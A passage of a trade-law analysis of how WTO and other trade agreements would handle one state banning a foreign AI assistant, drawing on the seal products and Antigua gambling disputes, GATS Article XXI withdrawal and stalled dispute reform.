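The EU kept its ban on seal products and corrected the exceptions. A 2015 regulation removed the exception for marine resource management. It kept the one for Inuit and other indigenous hunts but required hunters to pay due regard to animal welfare, and it let the European Commission limit imports if a hunt became mainly commercial. The Commission also recognised the government of Nunavut as a certifying body, so that Canadian Inuit could use the exception. A could similarly put its own company's assistant under the same limit as B's.

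The United States, by contrast, kept the three betting statutes, and in June 2007 Antigua asked for permission to retaliate by $3.443 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, less than 1% of that. They assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horse races, so Antigua could not count the rest of the American betting market as a loss.

The same reasoning could make retaliation over an AI ban very small. Suppose 50,000 of the assistant's million users in A had paid $20 a month, so that the ban cost B's company $12 million a year in subscriptions. A might argue that it could have complied by suspending the domestic assistant too, in which case B's company would still have sold nothing. Arbitrators might reject this argument, but B could not simply claim the whole $12 million.

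B would also need trade obligations to A whose suspension would hurt A. A chart by WKO, the Austrian chamber of commerce, shows that retaliation normally starts in the same sector as the violation and can extend to other sectors, then to other agreements. Antigua asked to suspend intellectual property rights because it is too small to hurt the United States by refusing its services. If B is a large economy, even $12 million in retaliation against a politically sensitive industry might put pressure on A.

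### Withdrawing the promise

On 4 May 2007, before the arbitrators had ruled, the United States announced that it would withdraw its commitment on gambling. GATS Article XXI lets a government change or withdraw a commitment that has been in force for three years, provided that it negotiates compensation with the affected Members. The government does not have to give a moral reason, produce test results or invoke an exception.

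Under the procedure reprinted by Weiler and colleagues, A would notify the WTO at least three months before withdrawing its promise on data processing. Other Members would have 45 days to say that the change affected them. A would then have three months to agree on compensation with each Member that did so, or longer if both sides wished. Compensation normally means opening another sector, and A must open it to every Member.

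If the talks failed, an affected Member would have another 45 days to ask for arbitration. A could not make the change until it had done what the arbitrators required. Their task is to keep A's commitments, taken together, at least as favourable to trade as before. If A went ahead anyway, the Members that took part in the arbitration could withdraw substantially equivalent benefits from A alone.

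The whole process, including the final 45 days for certifying the new schedule, would take about three months if nobody claimed compensation and close to a year if somebody went to arbitration. Either is faster than an ordinary dispute. At the end, A would owe B neither market access nor national treatment for the service, so A could block every foreign assistant and keep its own.

Even after withdrawing its commitment, the state could not block B's assistant while admitting a like one from State C, because it would still owe most-favoured-nation treatment. Article XXI of the GATS also would not help it ban a talking toy, which is a good and falls under the GATT. The GATT has a procedure for renegotiating tariffs, but none for offering compensation in exchange for an exemption from its general rule against import bans.

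The United States and China have the most developers to protect and could demand a lot of compensation, so A would do better to withdraw its commitment only for general-purpose assistants, rather than for all data processing. Many other Members might also claim compensation. In 2007 Antigua urged every government to do so, arguing that even a Member with no betting industry could lose future business. By the end of that year the United States had agreed on compensation with the EU, Canada and Japan, including commitments on warehousing and technical testing.

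Antigua's complaint about the withdrawal is hard to dismiss. Its representative told the other Members that something was "clearly wrong" if a government could lose after years of litigation and then withdraw the commitment it had broken. He said that the United States might escape future claims this way but still owed Antigua the access it had won. A state could avoid that argument by using Article XXI before it blocks any service, but it would have to wait several months, so it would still need an exception to act against an urgent danger.

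A's best argument against B may be that A's schedule never covered chat assistants. Asking to withdraw them would weaken that argument by suggesting that the schedule did cover them. The United States tried to avoid this problem by calling its withdrawal a clarification of a mistake.

### Other places to bring a claim

Many trade agreements copy the WTO exceptions. The CPTPP and the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada carry over the public morals exceptions for goods and services, so A could make much the same defence under either agreement. Its obligations may be wider, because both agreements open every service sector that a government has not expressly reserved.

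These agreements have no Appellate Body, so a losing state cannot block a ruling by appealing to one that has stopped functioning, as it can at the WTO. In December 2024 a panel under the North American agreement ruled against Mexico's restrictions on genetically modified corn, which Mexico had defended partly on grounds of public morals. Mexico declared the restrictions without effect less than two months later. Mexico had other reasons to comply because it depends heavily on the US market, but the case shows that a losing state may have fewer ways to delay outside the WTO.

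Rules specific to digital trade are also spreading. In March 2026, 66 Members adopted interim arrangements for bringing an e-commerce agreement into force, according to eTrade for all's *Members adopt a pathway to bring E‑Commerce Agreement into force* (2026). If A and B both took part, the agreement might place an obligation on A that A's old schedule does not contain, and B could rely on it.

B's company could also bring its own claim if an investment treaty protects it. Huawei did this in 2022, after Sweden excluded its equipment from 5G networks. An investment tribunal can award money for past losses, which a WTO panel cannot, and the company does not need its government's help. But the treaty has to cover an investment in A. An office, a data centre or a local subsidiary would probably count, but a website run from outside A probably would not. The company would then have to show something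 like expropriation or unfair treatment, and a government that had followed a published test and given the company time to fix the fault would have a fairly strong defence.

### What force a ruling still has

Naidu argues that a powerful government can ignore the law. The United States can appeal and keep its bonus indefinitely, and even a complainant with an adopted ruling often lacks the market power to retaliate effectively. USTR (2026) responded to the clean energy report by expressing "serious doubts" about the WTO's capacity to regulate trade and promising to "always take necessary measures to support U.S. jobs".

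Howse (2026), in *The World Trade Organization After Trump*, thinks counting compliance misses much of what international law does. Even when governments break the rules, the rules can change how they argue and what they put on the agenda. The WTO also remains a place where governments exchange information and press each other to explain their policies. Howse points out that trade law had to accommodate powerful governments long before the present crisis.

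Some evidence supports this. China and Turkey have repeatedly asked the WTO to delay considering a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese electric vehicles, because they are still negotiating. Neither could sensibly ignore the report in those talks. Naidu herself recommends a drafting guide to help developing countries write laws that meet the standard of the clean energy ruling.

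But she also describes a March 2026 EU proposal that ties public support to goods made in the EU, much as the American bonus did. The European Commission published the proposal within weeks of the panel report, and the ruling had no obvious influence on it.

Governments are also starting to retaliate outside WTO rules. In principle, B may retaliate only after it has an adopted ruling and A has had a reasonable time to comply, which Howse says can be up to 18 months. An appeal into the void would therefore deprive B of both the ruling and lawful WTO retaliation. Since 2021, however, EU law has allowed the EU to retaliate against a government that appeals into the void and refuses arbitration. China put duties of up to 100% on Canadian farm and fish products without waiting for a ruling, which the United States complained about at a meeting reported by Third World Network.

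A small state that blocks an assistant from a large economy should worry more about retaliation than about a panel ruling. Its best protection may still be a lawful order with published reasons, because that makes other governments more likely to support it if the larger state retaliates. A large state has less to fear, and may care about the ruling mainly because it wants to rely on the same rules when another state blocks its own companies.

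Dispute reform does not look close. The ministerial conference at Yaoundé in March 2026 produced no meaningful outcome on it, according to Trade β Blog's *TIMELINE* (2026). *TIMELINE* finds convergence only on helping developing countries use the dispute system, with no reported movement even on that since December 2024. Seun, in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, calls dispute reform a "footnote" at Yaoundé and thinks the interim arrangement is a better guide to the future. The General Council met later in the year but reached no concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

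In October, Members held an information session that covered making panel reports final, one of two ideas under discussion that would matter a great deal for an AI ban. Final reports would stop appeals into the void but leave nobody to correct a panel's mistakes. Without an appeal, for example, the gambling panel's view that the United States had to negotiate with Antigua first would have stood.

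The United States has also proposed that no panel review a government's use of the security exception, for goods or for services. Naidu notes that three quarters of the Members could adopt this as an official interpretation, without the unanimity that most reforms need. If they did, A could defend its block by calling the assistant a security threat, regardless of its test results, and B could respond by blocking A's assistant in the same way.
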